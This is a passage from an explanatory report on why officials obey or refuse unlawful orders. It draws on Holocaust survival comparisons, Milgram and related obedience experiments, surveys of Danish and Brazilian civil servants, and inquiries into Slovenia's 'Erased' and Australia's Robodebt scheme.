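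- **Timing.** Forced labour in Germany pushed many Belgians and French people into hiding from October 1942, and the networks that formed also helped Jews. Similar Dutch networks grew only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when most of the Jews who would be deported had already gone.

Several factors favoured the Jews of Denmark, about 99% of whom survived. The Danish cabinet stayed in office until August 1943 and would not accept anti-Jewish laws, so there was no register and no yellow star. When the Germans attempted a roundup that October, Danish police mostly did not help, and more than 7,000 people escaped by boat to Sweden. But Sweden was also close and willing to take them, the community was small, Germany was by then losing the war, and a German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, had leaked the date of the roundup. Danish officials' refusal to cooperate probably mattered a good deal,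 but a comparison of national death rates cannot show how much.

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) argues that historians should compare places within a country rather than whole countries. Survival rates varied widely between Dutch towns. For example, 12% of Jews survived in Winschoten and 67% in Zeist. Jews had to register in the same way everywhere, so efficient registration cannot explain the variation. Croes and Peter Tammes analysed the 47 municipalities that had at least 100 Jewish inhabitants. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German, but a pro-German mayor made no significant difference. If the mayors who kept their posts had effectively obstructed the deportations, more Jews should have survived in their towns than in those with pro-German mayors, but 47 municipalities are too few to rule out a modest effect.

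Croes and Tammes also tested the common claim that Dutch deference to authority led to more deaths. They measured deference by how closely Christians in each town followed their religious leaders' advice on which parties to vote for. More Jews survived in the more deferential towns, which suggests that deferring to religious leaders did not mean obeying the Germans.

The contrast is even sharper between Brussels and Antwerp, which had Belgium's two largest Jewish communities. In June 1942 the mayors of greater Brussels refused to hand out yellow stars, and the Germans had to find other ways to distribute them. Antwerp's administration handed out about 15,000, according to The Brussels Times' *The Year of Silence*, and that summer the German security police made the city's police help with roundups. Croes gives survival rates of 63% for Brussels and 35% for Antwerp. The cities also differed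 in other ways, including the strength of local antisemitism, so the mayors' refusal may not account for the gap. Most members of the advisory committee for *La Belgique docile* thought its draft conclusion paid too little attention to context, particularly in interpreting how the two cities' authorities behaved that summer.

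## What laboratory experiments on obedience found

An experimenter can give many people the same order and change one circumstance at a time, which historians comparing Brussels with Antwerp cannot do. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began the best-known experiments of this kind in 1961, the year of Eichmann's trial. He reasoned that even if one man had conceived the Nazi killings, they could have happened only because very many people obeyed.

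### Milgram's procedure

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men from the New Haven area answered an advertisement for a study of memory. They received $4.50 and could keep it whatever happened after they arrived. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to punish every wrong answer with an electric shock, moving one switch higher each time. The panel had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The shocks were fake, but at 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

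When a teacher balked, the experimenter gave up to four set replies in order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the procedure expected at most 3 people in 100 to reach 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh as they continued.

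These results do not give a general rate of human obedience. Milgram adjusted the procedure beforehand to get a high rate, as Russell (2024) describes in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*. Russell also takes seriously an old objection that many participants guessed Yale would never let anyone come to real harm. But when Milgram asked them later, 80% said they had fully or probably believed the shocks were real, and researchers who reanalysed his data for Scientific American also found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed. Obedient participants had a good reason to claim they had seen through the trick, so these answers are fairly strong evidence that most had not.

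### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram went on to run 23 versions, most with 40 participants and some with 20. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to the highest voltage. In total, 323 of 740 people (44%) obeyed, but the rate varied greatly from one version to another.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions while someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
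| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Baseline, with the learner's cries audible from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room but can be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
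| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Obedience fell sharply when fellow teachers rebelled, but changed little when they urged the participant to obey. In the rebellion version, two actors playing teachers refused to go on, and the experimenter told the participant to continue without them. Nine out of ten participants then refused to finish. A regression by Haslam and colleagues, which adjusts for other differences between versions, implies that the rebellion cut the odds of full obedience by about 92% and that conflicting orders cut them by about 87%. Each estimate comes from a single version with few participants, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the drops are too large to attribute to chance.

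Participants also obeyed orders to stop. In one version, the experimenter told them to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 participants stopped. The setting made little difference. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a run-down office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people still went to the end, which was not significantly fewer than at Yale after controlling for the other differences in the regression.

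Obedience was highest in the version that most resembles office work. The participant did a necessary job, reading out the questions, while a colleague inflicted the pain. A clerk who corrects a list of deportees is in much the same position.

### Experiments closer to an office

Meeus and Raaijmakers, two psychologists at Utrecht, designed an experiment around the kind of harm that administrators do (*Administrative Obedience*, 1986). They told participants that a man had come to the laboratory to take a test for a job. As part of a research project on stress, the participants were to make him nervous during the test by reading out 15 increasingly discouraging remarks about his performance. The applicant, played by an actor, objected and became more and more upset, and eventually failed the test and stayed unemployed.

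Of the 24 people who received these orders, 22 made every remark. They told the researchers that they thought the orders were unfair and had not enjoyed the task. None of the 15 people in a control group, who could stop whenever they liked, made all 15 remarks. Most people therefore did not want to ruin the man's chances, and the order accounts for the difference between the groups.

Obedience fell in the same circumstances as in Milgram's laboratory. When the experimenter left the room, about 36% of participants made all the remarks, and when two peers rebelled, about 16% did. Meeus and Raaijmakers describe a later variation in *Obedience in Modern Society* (1995), in which participants first signed a statement accepting legal liability for any harm to the applicant. About 30% obeyed fully, which suggests that people who expect to be held legally liable are much more likely to refuse. Officials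 who expect their government to protect them are more like the participants in the original experiment, 92% of whom obeyed.

A planning game run in Germany since the early 1970s comes closer still to the work that Eichmann's department shared with the railways. Players took posts in a railway company and organised the transport of foreign workers to a region contaminated by radiation (Kühl 2009, *Ordinary Organizations*). They fitted out the carriages, kept the cost of food down and checked whether the workers were fit for labour on arrival. They could communicate only in writing. Nobody told them outright that these were forced deportations, but they could work it out from their papers. Of about 350 groups, averaging 15 people each, only one called the game off. The organisers used the game mostly for political education and kept incomplete records. The players knew that the trains were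 imaginary, though they had been told to behave as they would in reality and in ways they could justify.

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses at their own workplace in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966). A man telephoned 22 hospital nurses, one at a time, gave the name of a doctor they did not know, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten". The researchers had made up this drug and put it in the medicine cabinet with a label that set the maximum dose at 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade nurses to accept such orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 were on their way to give the dose when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would not have given it.

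Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. The order was for an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and came in the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff. The nurses could consult each other. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the dose as ordered. Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, and nursing had also changed in the decade between the two studies, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from knowing the drug and how much from having a colleague to ask. Still, their set-up is more like an ordinary workplace than Hofling's, and their result suggests that professionals can recognise a bad order when they have relevant knowledge and colleagues to consult.

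*To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, describes an experiment that was unusual because participants could report the authority as well as refuse. An experimenter in Amsterdam told 149 students about a planned study of sensory deprivation, and said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He then asked the students to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting their friends, with no mention of the dangers, and left them alone to think. Forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee were in the next room.

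| | What 138 other students predicted for themselves | What the 149 students did |
|---|---|---|
| Write the statement | 4% | 77% |
| Refuse | 32% | 14% |
| Report the study | 65% | 9% |

Different students made the predictions and faced the request, but both groups came from the same university, and the gap between predictions and behavior is very large. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask serving officials how they would respond to an unlawful order.

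### Did obedient participants follow the instructions?

A recent study of the original sound recordings of Milgram's experiments casts doubt on whether participants carried out the procedure faithfully, as the usual reading assumes. On that reading, they did terrible things because they were following what looked like a legitimate scientific procedure. As Petrova reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 sessions from four versions close to the baseline. For each shock, the participant, acting as teacher, had five steps to complete: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted how often the teacher skipped a step or did it in a way that made it pointless.

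The fully obedient participants always pressed the shock lever, but none followed the whole procedure from start to finish. On average, they broke it in 48.4% of their sequences, compared with 30.6% for participants who later quit, counting only sequences before they quit. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. He could not have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. The experimenter seldom corrected them.

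If the obedient participants had thought they were helping with a study of memory, they should have taken more care that the learner could hear the questions. By the end, little of the experiment remained except the order to hurt someone. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence was coercive, because the stated rules had lapsed but he still expected the shocks. The recordings don't show participants' motives, though, and a frightened person may skip steps without having given up on the study's purpose. The gap between obedient and disobedient participants may also partly reflect the length of their sessions. Rule-breaking rose once the learner began to protest loudly and stayed high to the end, and only the obedient participants went through that whole period.

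The study suggests that one warning sign in a government office is that it continues to issue deportation orders or cancel licences after its staff have stopped holding hearings or reading the files. Some of the participants who eventually refused had followed every step until then, but Heldring's result for towns with many *Beamte* gives some reason to doubt that people who follow procedure carefully are more likely to refuse.

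### Three explanations

Milgram argued in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that people inside a hierarchy can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Some experiments with real but mild shocks support this explanation. Le and Caspar's *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* summarises earlier studies in which people under orders felt less responsible than people who chose freely. They also felt less in control, according to an indirect measure. People tend to judge the interval between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result, and orders weakened this effect.

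Other evidence counts against the agentic state. Milgram's obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves, although Milgram asked them after they had had time to feel guilty. In experiments described by Neuroscience News, researchers told people to shred insects in a coffee grinder that had been secretly altered. Those who complied reported feeling more responsible when the grinder held insects than when it held ordinary objects.

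In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) tried to make participants feel responsible for the learner by having them teach him the material first. Of the 40 participants who taught him, 31 continued to 150 volts, where the experiment ended, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant, though those who had taught him needed more prompting, so the study is at best modest evidence that feeling responsible for the learner reduces obedience.

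The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue for "engaged followership", the view that people obey because they identify with the authority's cause, in this case science. *Shock Treatment*, an article supporting them, cites historical research that agrees with Lozowick about the commitment of Nazi functionaries. Supporters also cite participants' reactions to the four replies. Participants often continued when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the experiment but refused when he told them they had no choice. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that this last reply failed partly because it contradicted an earlier assurance that participants could leave.

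Recent tests have mostly counted against engaged followership. Le and Caspar found no effect of how strongly participants identified with the experimenter on how often they refused to send shocks. They compared people above and below the middle score, a crude method that could miss a small effect, but earlier studies of the same design in several countries also found no reliable link. Grzyb and colleagues found that people obeyed just as readily when they thought the memory test was commercial marketing research. The sloppy procedure on Milgram's tapes is also hard to reconcile with this account.

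A third explanation is that many participants wanted to stop but could not face the confrontation. Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off. Künstler (2024), whose results Grzyb and Dolinski report, sorted Milgram's versions by whether stopping required an open clash. On average, 55% of participants went to the end in versions that required one, and 11% in versions that did not. Künstler sorted the versions long after the results were known, and they differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the version in which the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, where some participants assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switches. They were willing to disobey as long as they did not have to tell him, much like officials who quietly delay an instruction instead of refusing it.

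None of these explanations covers all the results, and Haslam and colleagues think the variety of influences they found is a problem for any single theory. The explanations have different implications for a government office. If people obey because they feel no responsibility, personal legal liability should produce more refusals, as it did in Utrecht. If they obey because they dread confrontation, a private channel for objections might help more. If they obey because they believe in the cause, neither measure will have much effect, and whom the office hires becomes very important.

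### From the laboratory to a government office

Kühl argues that the experiments are about organisations, because participants joined voluntarily and accepted in advance that someone else would direct them, as employees do when they take a job. On this view, the results should apply better to civil servants than to people in general. Governments also divide their work into small tasks done far from the victim, and Milgram's participants obeyed most under that arrangement.

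Officials have advantages that his participants lacked. They can talk to colleagues, and the experiments suggest that seeing two people refuse can lead most others to refuse. They can also ask a lawyer. Most participants stopped when two experimenters disagreed, and an official whose legal department says the minister's order is illegal is in roughly the same position. But the minister can look for another lawyer who approves the order, and if the first is overruled or dismissed, the official may again hear only one opinion.

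Having more time could make officials either more or less likely to refuse than Milgram's participants were. The participants had to decide within an hour, in a situation they had never imagined, while an official can think about an order overnight and read the statute. But an official also has months to get used to each small step before the next one comes.

The laboratory figures are probably too low as estimates of how often officials comply. Participants could walk out without losing anything or having to see the experimenter again, but an official who refuses may lose a salary, a pension and a profession, and has to face the same superior the next day. On the other hand, almost none of the participants were ordered to break the rules of their own profession. Hofling's nurses were, and nearly all of them complied, but in Rank and Jacobson's study most of the nurses did not comply.

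The experiments provide little evidence on whether refusal stops the act, because Milgram's experimenter ended the session if the participant still refused after the fourth prompt, and no one took the participant's place. The version with rebellious peers comes closest to testing replacement, since the participant was in effect taking over from two people who had just refused, and 36 of 40 participants also refused to continue to the end. However, a minister can usually choose a replacement, while Milgram's experimenter had to use whoever had answered the advertisement.

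## What surveys and interviews of serving officials found

Researchers in Denmark, Brazil and the United States have asked several thousand officials what they would do if given an improper order, or what they did when they received one.

### Two illegal requests in Denmark

Bischoff (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, analysed a survey of officials in six Danish ministries about two imaginary requests from their minister. In the first, the minister wants some rules changed quickly by administrative order. The official's office has concluded that only parliament can make the change, but the minister thinks the matter is too small to take to parliament. In the second, the minister would be pleased to see a particular applicant succeed. The press and the public are on the applicant's side, but the official believes the law doesn't allow the application to be approved.

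Danish officials normally have to follow instructions, but they must refuse clearly illegal ones. Two professors of administrative law judged both requests clearly illegal. Even so, about 23% of the 1,883 officials in the analysis said they would help with the rule change, and 8% with the application. The survey's response rate was high, at 69%. Denmark recruits its officials on merit and has very little corruption, so the results don't come from an unusually weak civil service.

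Bischoff's way of sorting the answers probably makes officials look more defiant than they were. Respondents could agree, agree but raise concerns, agree only after a direct order and with an unambiguous warning, or clearly refuse. She counted the third answer as resistance, although the two professors thought it debatable whether it met the duty to refuse. An official who gave that answer would still draft the illegal rule if a minister ordered it. The share who would refuse outright is therefore at most 77% for the rule change, and could be much lower.

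Officials with law degrees were the least likely to help with the rule change. The odds of complying were 2.4 to 2.9 times as high among other graduates. Junior staff were more willing than their superiors, and staff in outlying agencies more willing than those in the central departments, who work closer to the minister. Bischoff had expected the departments to be more compliant. She suggests that officials there may know better how such answers will look in the newspapers, but thinks it more likely that they see how badly an illegal instruction could damage their minister.

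She writes that the pattern was similar for the second request, but her appendix only partly supports this, because economists and political scientists were no more willing than lawyers to help the applicant. Far fewer people agreed to that request, so the estimates are less certain, but the effect of legal training may depend on the kind of illegality.

At the end of the questionnaire, 386 officials added comments. Those who wrote that refusing would harm their careers had 2.7 times the odds of complying with the first request, which would raise a 23% chance of complying to about 45%. Those who wrote that responsibility lay with their superiors had 1.8 times the odds. One official who routinely points out illegality wrote that "if my superior wants the illegal solution, I carry out the task", and keeps a written record for protection, although Danish law does not accept a superior's wishes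 as an excuse.

These comments fit the Utrecht experiment, in which people who had accepted legal liability obeyed much less often. But only 37 officials mentioned their careers and 60 mentioned responsibility. They also wrote their comments after answering the dilemmas, so some may have been justifying an answer they had just given.

### Harmful and undemocratic orders in Brazil

The main Brazilian studies covered policies that were harmful or undemocratic, but not necessarily unlawful. For *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2021), Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues surveyed federal officials in 2017 under President Michel Temer. Temer had taken office after his elected predecessor was impeached, and his approval rating had fallen to 3% in some polls. The researchers asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy the officials were convinced was against the public interest and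 could cause significant harm. About 1,700 officials said how often they would respond in each of six ways.

| Response | Would do this often or almost always |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit rather than implement it | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately try to disobey and not implement it | 25.1% |
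| Privately try to undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

None of these responses is an open refusal. An official could argue with management and then carry out the policy, leave, or disobey in secret. The scale also suits quitting poorly, because a person can quit a job only once. Still, the table shows that most officials would rather argue than obstruct, and 7.5% said they would never or rarely do any of these things.

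Officials who scored higher on public service motivation (a 16-statement scale covering, for example, readiness to make sacrifices for society) were more willing to argue, quit and sabotage. The link was strongest for arguing and weakest for sabotage. Officials whose superiors watched them closely, or who thought the government could easily dismiss them, were less willing to sabotage.

The officials most willing to resist were also the most likely to say they would leave. Among those who said they would often quit, 11% were willing to commit sabotage, compared with 3% of the rest. If they act on what they said, a leader who pushes harmful policies for long enough will end up with a more compliant staff without dismissing anyone. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, however, that many people who tell researchers they will quit never do.

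Later Brazilian studies dealt more directly with attacks on democracy. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), João Guedes-Neto and Guy Peters found that officials were willing to shirk or sabotage policies that they saw as restricting rights such as freedom of the press. People may not admit this when asked directly, so Guedes-Neto, in *Bureaucrats’ willingness to resist democratic backsliding*, used list experiments with 557 treasury attorneys. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements apply to them, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. The attorneys were widely willing to shirk undemocratic orders and somewhat less willing to sabotage them.

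In a 2023 experiment described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Mariana Costa Silveira and five colleagues gave federal officials hypothetical situations that varied features of the workplace, such as colleagues' support and protection for whistleblowers. Support from peers and professional associations made officials more willing to resist openly, as did credible channels for complaint. Officials were less willing to resist in silence when peers disagreed. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people rarely defy an authority alone.

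### Officials who describe what they did

Interviews can cover real orders, but the people who agree to talk about their resistance are rarely typical. Kucinskas and Costa Silveira (2025), in *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, used interviews with 79 American and 82 Brazilian civil servants to study principled acts that carried personal risk under Presidents Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro. Supportive professional cultures, strong networks and commitment to the agency's mission helped people to act. Brazilians tended to act together and openly, while Americans more often acted alone and cautiously. Because the study focused on episodes of courage, it cannot show how many officials in the same position did nothing.

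Costa Silveira and her colleagues had earlier interviewed 400 Brazilian civil servants, who described intense questioning, threats and lawsuits when they resisted. Tenure gave only partial protection, because the government could remove a tenured official from a managerial post. The Washington Brazil Office's *The relationship between politicians and bureaucrats during the Bolsonaro government* lists refusing to sign documents among the ways individual officials reacted, so at least some of the resistance was refusal in the strict sense.

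Alexandra Hall Hall's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021) combines her own story with interviews and case studies of other British and American officials. She resigned in December 2019 after 33 years as a British diplomat, having struggled with the decision for months. Her job at the embassy in Washington was to explain Brexit to Americans, and she believed the government wanted her to mislead them, in breach of her duty to act with integrity.

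Some of the other accounts show that motives for resigning can be mixed. Jill Rutter, who resigned as press secretary to the British chancellor Gordon Brown in 1997, said she could not bear working for him and felt that his political advisers were undercutting her. Hall Hall also accepts that her interviewees may have remembered their conduct as better than it was.

Her sources are more useful on what dissent achieved, since they had less reason to flatter themselves about it. Eric Rubin, a career diplomat who led the American Foreign Service Association, told her that resignations rarely affect policy, and that those over the invasion of Iraq had no effect on the decision to invade. Rubin had stayed in his own job, which may have influenced his view.

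He had instead used the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets staff send objections to senior leaders. In 1993 he and 12 others signed a memo against US policy on Bosnia. The secretary of state met them and said he had already considered their arguments. Harry Kopp, another former State Department official, wrote in 2017 that the channel had carried about ten messages a year since it opened, and that only a handful had affected policy. These messages concerned policy in general, and most were probably not about unlawful orders, but they suggest that officials who object and go on doing their jobs seldom stop what they object to.

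### From stated willingness to behaviour

Guedes-Neto (2026), in *Experimentos de survey na administração pública brasileira*, warns that fewer officials may sabotage authoritarian policies at work than say they would in a survey, because resistance has real consequences. This gap would resemble the one between predicted and actual defiance in the laboratory. A list experiment makes an honest answer safer but does not solve this problem, because an official may honestly expect to refuse and then give way to a superior in person.

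The Danish figure of 23% is more likely to be too low than too high, because admitting a willingness to break the law is embarrassing, even in a survey. In 2022 an official inquiry strongly criticised top Danish civil servants for failing to ensure that the government had a legal basis for destroying the country's entire mink population during the coronavirus pandemic. That decision had much the same defect as Bischoff's imaginary rule change, so the case offers some support for a higher figure, though one case cannot confirm a percentage.

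The Brazilian figures are harder to correct. Only 15% of those invited answered the 2017 survey, and fewer than 1% completed the 2023 one. People who care strongly about resistance may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Schuster and colleagues found that early respondents were no more public-spirited than those who needed several reminders, which is mildly reassuring. The 2023 survey took place after Bolsonaro had left office, so officials could speak more freely, but they could also more safely claim that they would have stood up to him.

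### Resistance to lawful policies

Schuster and colleagues' survey counts resistance to lawful policies as well as unlawful ones. An official who quietly wrecks a lawful spending cut because she thinks it will hurt the poor would count as a resister. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a policy officials consider harmful may only reflect different values, and that sabotaging it may undermine democracy. They hoped to avoid this problem by studying a president widely seen as corrupt and illegitimate, but such a president can still issue lawful policies, and their question did not mention him. Rosemary O'Leary, in *The New Guerrilla Government* (2017), uses the term "guerrilla government" for all work by public servants against their superiors' wishes, whether the policy they oppose is lawful or not.

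The main objection to praising officials who resist is that the habit that protects citizens from an unlawful order may also deprive voters of the policies they chose. Adam White's *Serving Two (or More) Masters* (2018) bases this objection on the US Constitution, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so the duty depends on subordinates carrying out decisions they dislike. White complains that staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) speak of their "mission" as if it were environmental protection in general, when the agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. He also blames Congress and the courts for allowing statutes so vague that staff can read almost any mission into them.

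His main example is a dispute over greenhouse gases under President George W. Bush. The administration held that the Clean Air Act gave the EPA no power to regulate them. Many career staff disagreed, and internal documents reached newspapers and campaign groups. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the administration. EPA staff celebrated the ruling, and the career lawyer who had drafted the agency's arguments called a colleague to say, "We won the case!"

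White thinks the leaks probably contributed to the result by damaging the administration's credibility, but he has little direct evidence that they swayed any of the five justices. The lawyer had also complied, by writing the brief for a position he opposed. The example is awkward for White because the majority concluded that the elected leadership had misread the statute and that the staff he accuses of pursuing their own mission had read it correctly.

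Jennifer Nou defends disobedience only under strict conditions in her 2019 article *Civil Servant Disobedience*, which Michael Herz reviewed for Jotwell. She has in mind career staff who openly and sincerely defy political appointees. They may do so when all of the following hold:

- Their superiors have stopped listening to advice from below.
- They have tried every internal route that was not futile.
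- They keep to matters within their expertise and follow the norms of their profession.
- They accept the legal consequences.
- Their superiors have clearly violated an important value, such as legality or scientific integrity.

Herz objects that the last condition concerns how clear the violation is but not how serious it is. A clear but trivial breach of procedure could satisfy it.

Nou and White disagree less than their starting points suggest. All four kinds of sabotage in the Brazilian survey fail Nou's test because they are secret, even if the policy is illegal. The EPA leaks fail for the same reason, and the meaning of the Clean Air Act was hardly clear, since four justices sided with the administration. An official who tells the Danish minister that the rule change is illegal and then openly declines to draft it comes much closer to meeting her conditions. White's argument doesn't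 require that official to obey, since the president's duty is to execute the laws. They still differ over orders that are lawful but deeply immoral, which Nou thinks might sometimes justify disobedience.

Neither Bischoff nor Schuster and colleagues separated resistance to unlawful orders from resistance to unwelcome ones. To do that, researchers would have to give officials two orders they dislike equally, one lawful and one not, and compare the answers. The experiments on undemocratic policies come closer, but an undemocratic policy can be lawful, as when a government with a legislative majority restricts the press through legislation.

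The first request in the Danish survey had almost no political content, saying only that the minister wanted "some rules" changed, so officials who refused were very unlikely to be resisting a policy they disliked. Lawyers refused most often, which suggests that many of them did so because of the law. In Brazil, by contrast, officials heard that the policy was harmful but not whether it was legal, so the quarter who would secretly disobey might do the same to a government acting lawfully.

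## Two inquiries into officials who carried out unlawful policies in democracies

Courts and public inquiries have examined what officials did with real orders, whereas surveys cover imaginary ones. Two of the best-documented cases come from democracies where officials had no reason to fear violence if they refused. In 1992 Slovenian officials removed about 26,000 people from the register of residents. Between 2015 and 2019 Australian officials ran "Robodebt", a scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Both policies belong in the top grade of unlawful orders.

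### The Slovenian circulars

When Slovenia declared independence from Yugoslavia on 25 June 1991, about 200,000 of its residents, a tenth of the population, were not Slovenian. A new law gave citizens of the other Yugoslav republics six months to apply for Slovenian citizenship on easy terms, and more than 170,000 people obtained it. Žgur (2026), in *The obedience dilemma*, traces what happened to the 26,000 or so who did not apply or whose applications failed:

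1. A second law, the Aliens Act, was to apply to them from 26 February 1992, two months after the deadline for citizenship. It did not say whether they would keep their permanent residence. For people who had already been foreigners under Yugoslav law, it said expressly that their permits remained valid.
2. The interior ministry decided what this silence meant. It trained staff from the local offices that kept the registers, and sent them a series of unpublished circulars.
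3. On 27 February a circular told the offices that the Aliens Act now covered this group, that they had to "resolve" these people's status, and that the registers needed "cleaning up". It added that the group's identity documents were no longer valid, even if a Slovenian authority had issued them and they had not expired.
4. Local officials deleted the names.

The "Erased", as they became known, were now in the country illegally. Many lost pensions, health care or the right to work, and the police could detain and deport them. Ana Mezga, who had moved from Croatia at 14 and had a job and two children in Slovenia, lost her status along with 25,671 others, according to the Council of Europe's *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia*.

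For seven years the courts, including the Supreme Court, accepted the ministry's reading of the law. In February 1999 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Aliens Act was unconstitutional because it set no conditions on which these people could obtain permanent residence. In April 2003 the same court found fault with a law meant to repair the damage because it did not recognise their residence from the date of the erasure. In the final ruling, in June 2012, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Slovenia had violated the rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy, and the ban on discrimination (*Slovenian authorities failed to fully regulate the issue of “erased” people*, 2012). According to the case summary *Kuric And Others v Slovenia*, the erasure was not "in accordance with the law" because Slovenian law had never clearly regulated its consequences.

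Žgur reports no objection or refusal by any of the local officials, though he allows that some may have protested privately. The national human rights ombudsman raised the issue in 1995, and the Constitutional Court ruled four years later.

### Why the local offices complied

Žgur argues that officials answer to both the law and the discipline of their organisation. The two rarely conflict, so officials get used to carrying out instructions without checking them. They obey an order because of its source, not its content. Circulars suit this habit because they look the same whatever they contain. Superiors also control promotions and transfers. Žgur quotes an Italian police officer who said that the law can be read in many ways and that the police choose the ministry's reading because their careers depend on the ministry.

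If he is right, a legal right to refuse will not achieve much by itself. Slovenia's Civil Servants Act, passed after the erasure, lets an official ask for a doubtful order to be put in writing and refuse it if it requires unlawful conduct. The official must refuse if carrying it out would be a crime.

But the case supports this theory less than Žgur suggests. He assumes that the local officials could and should have known the order was unlawful. The Aliens Act was vague, the ministry was the body authorised to apply it, and the country's highest ordinary court later agreed with the ministry. The instruction to treat valid Slovenian documents as worthless should have raised questions, but many clerks may have seen nothing illegal in it. Žgur has no evidence from the clerks themselves about what they thought in 1992, so we can't tell whether they complied out of habit or ignorance.

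### How averaging created a debt

In Australia, some officials knew about the legal problem with Robodebt before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and the law. The law based each person's benefit on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals from employers. Robodebt divided a person's total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

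A hypothetical casual worker has the same employer all year. For the first 13 fortnights she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. For the next 13 she gets no shifts, reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. In this example, she may earn $150 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and each extra dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
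| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | ($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

With the 10% penalty the scheme could add, she would owe $6,077.50, though she had reported everything correctly. She could disprove the debt by producing evidence of what she had earned each fortnight, possibly five years earlier. If she did not, the debt stood, and the government could take it from her benefits or tax refund.

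Averaging was sometimes lawful. Before Robodebt, officials had used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. The government defended averaging as a long-standing practice and said it used averages only as a last resort, when people had not supplied better information. But the lack of a payslip did not show that someone's income had been steady.

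Previously, compliance officers contacted recipients and employers before deciding that a debt existed, and they reviewed about 20,000 files for each year. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments over three years, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it removed most of the opportunities for an official to notice a mistake. One whistleblower said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied.

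### Legal advice before the launch

The former judge Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, into the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out its findings. In late 2014 a DSS lawyer, Anne Pulford, approved advice that debts calculated from annual averages might not be consistent with the law. A DSS policy official, David Mason, called the plan flawed for the same reason. In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross strongly advised against it. DHS's own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff worked out by hand.

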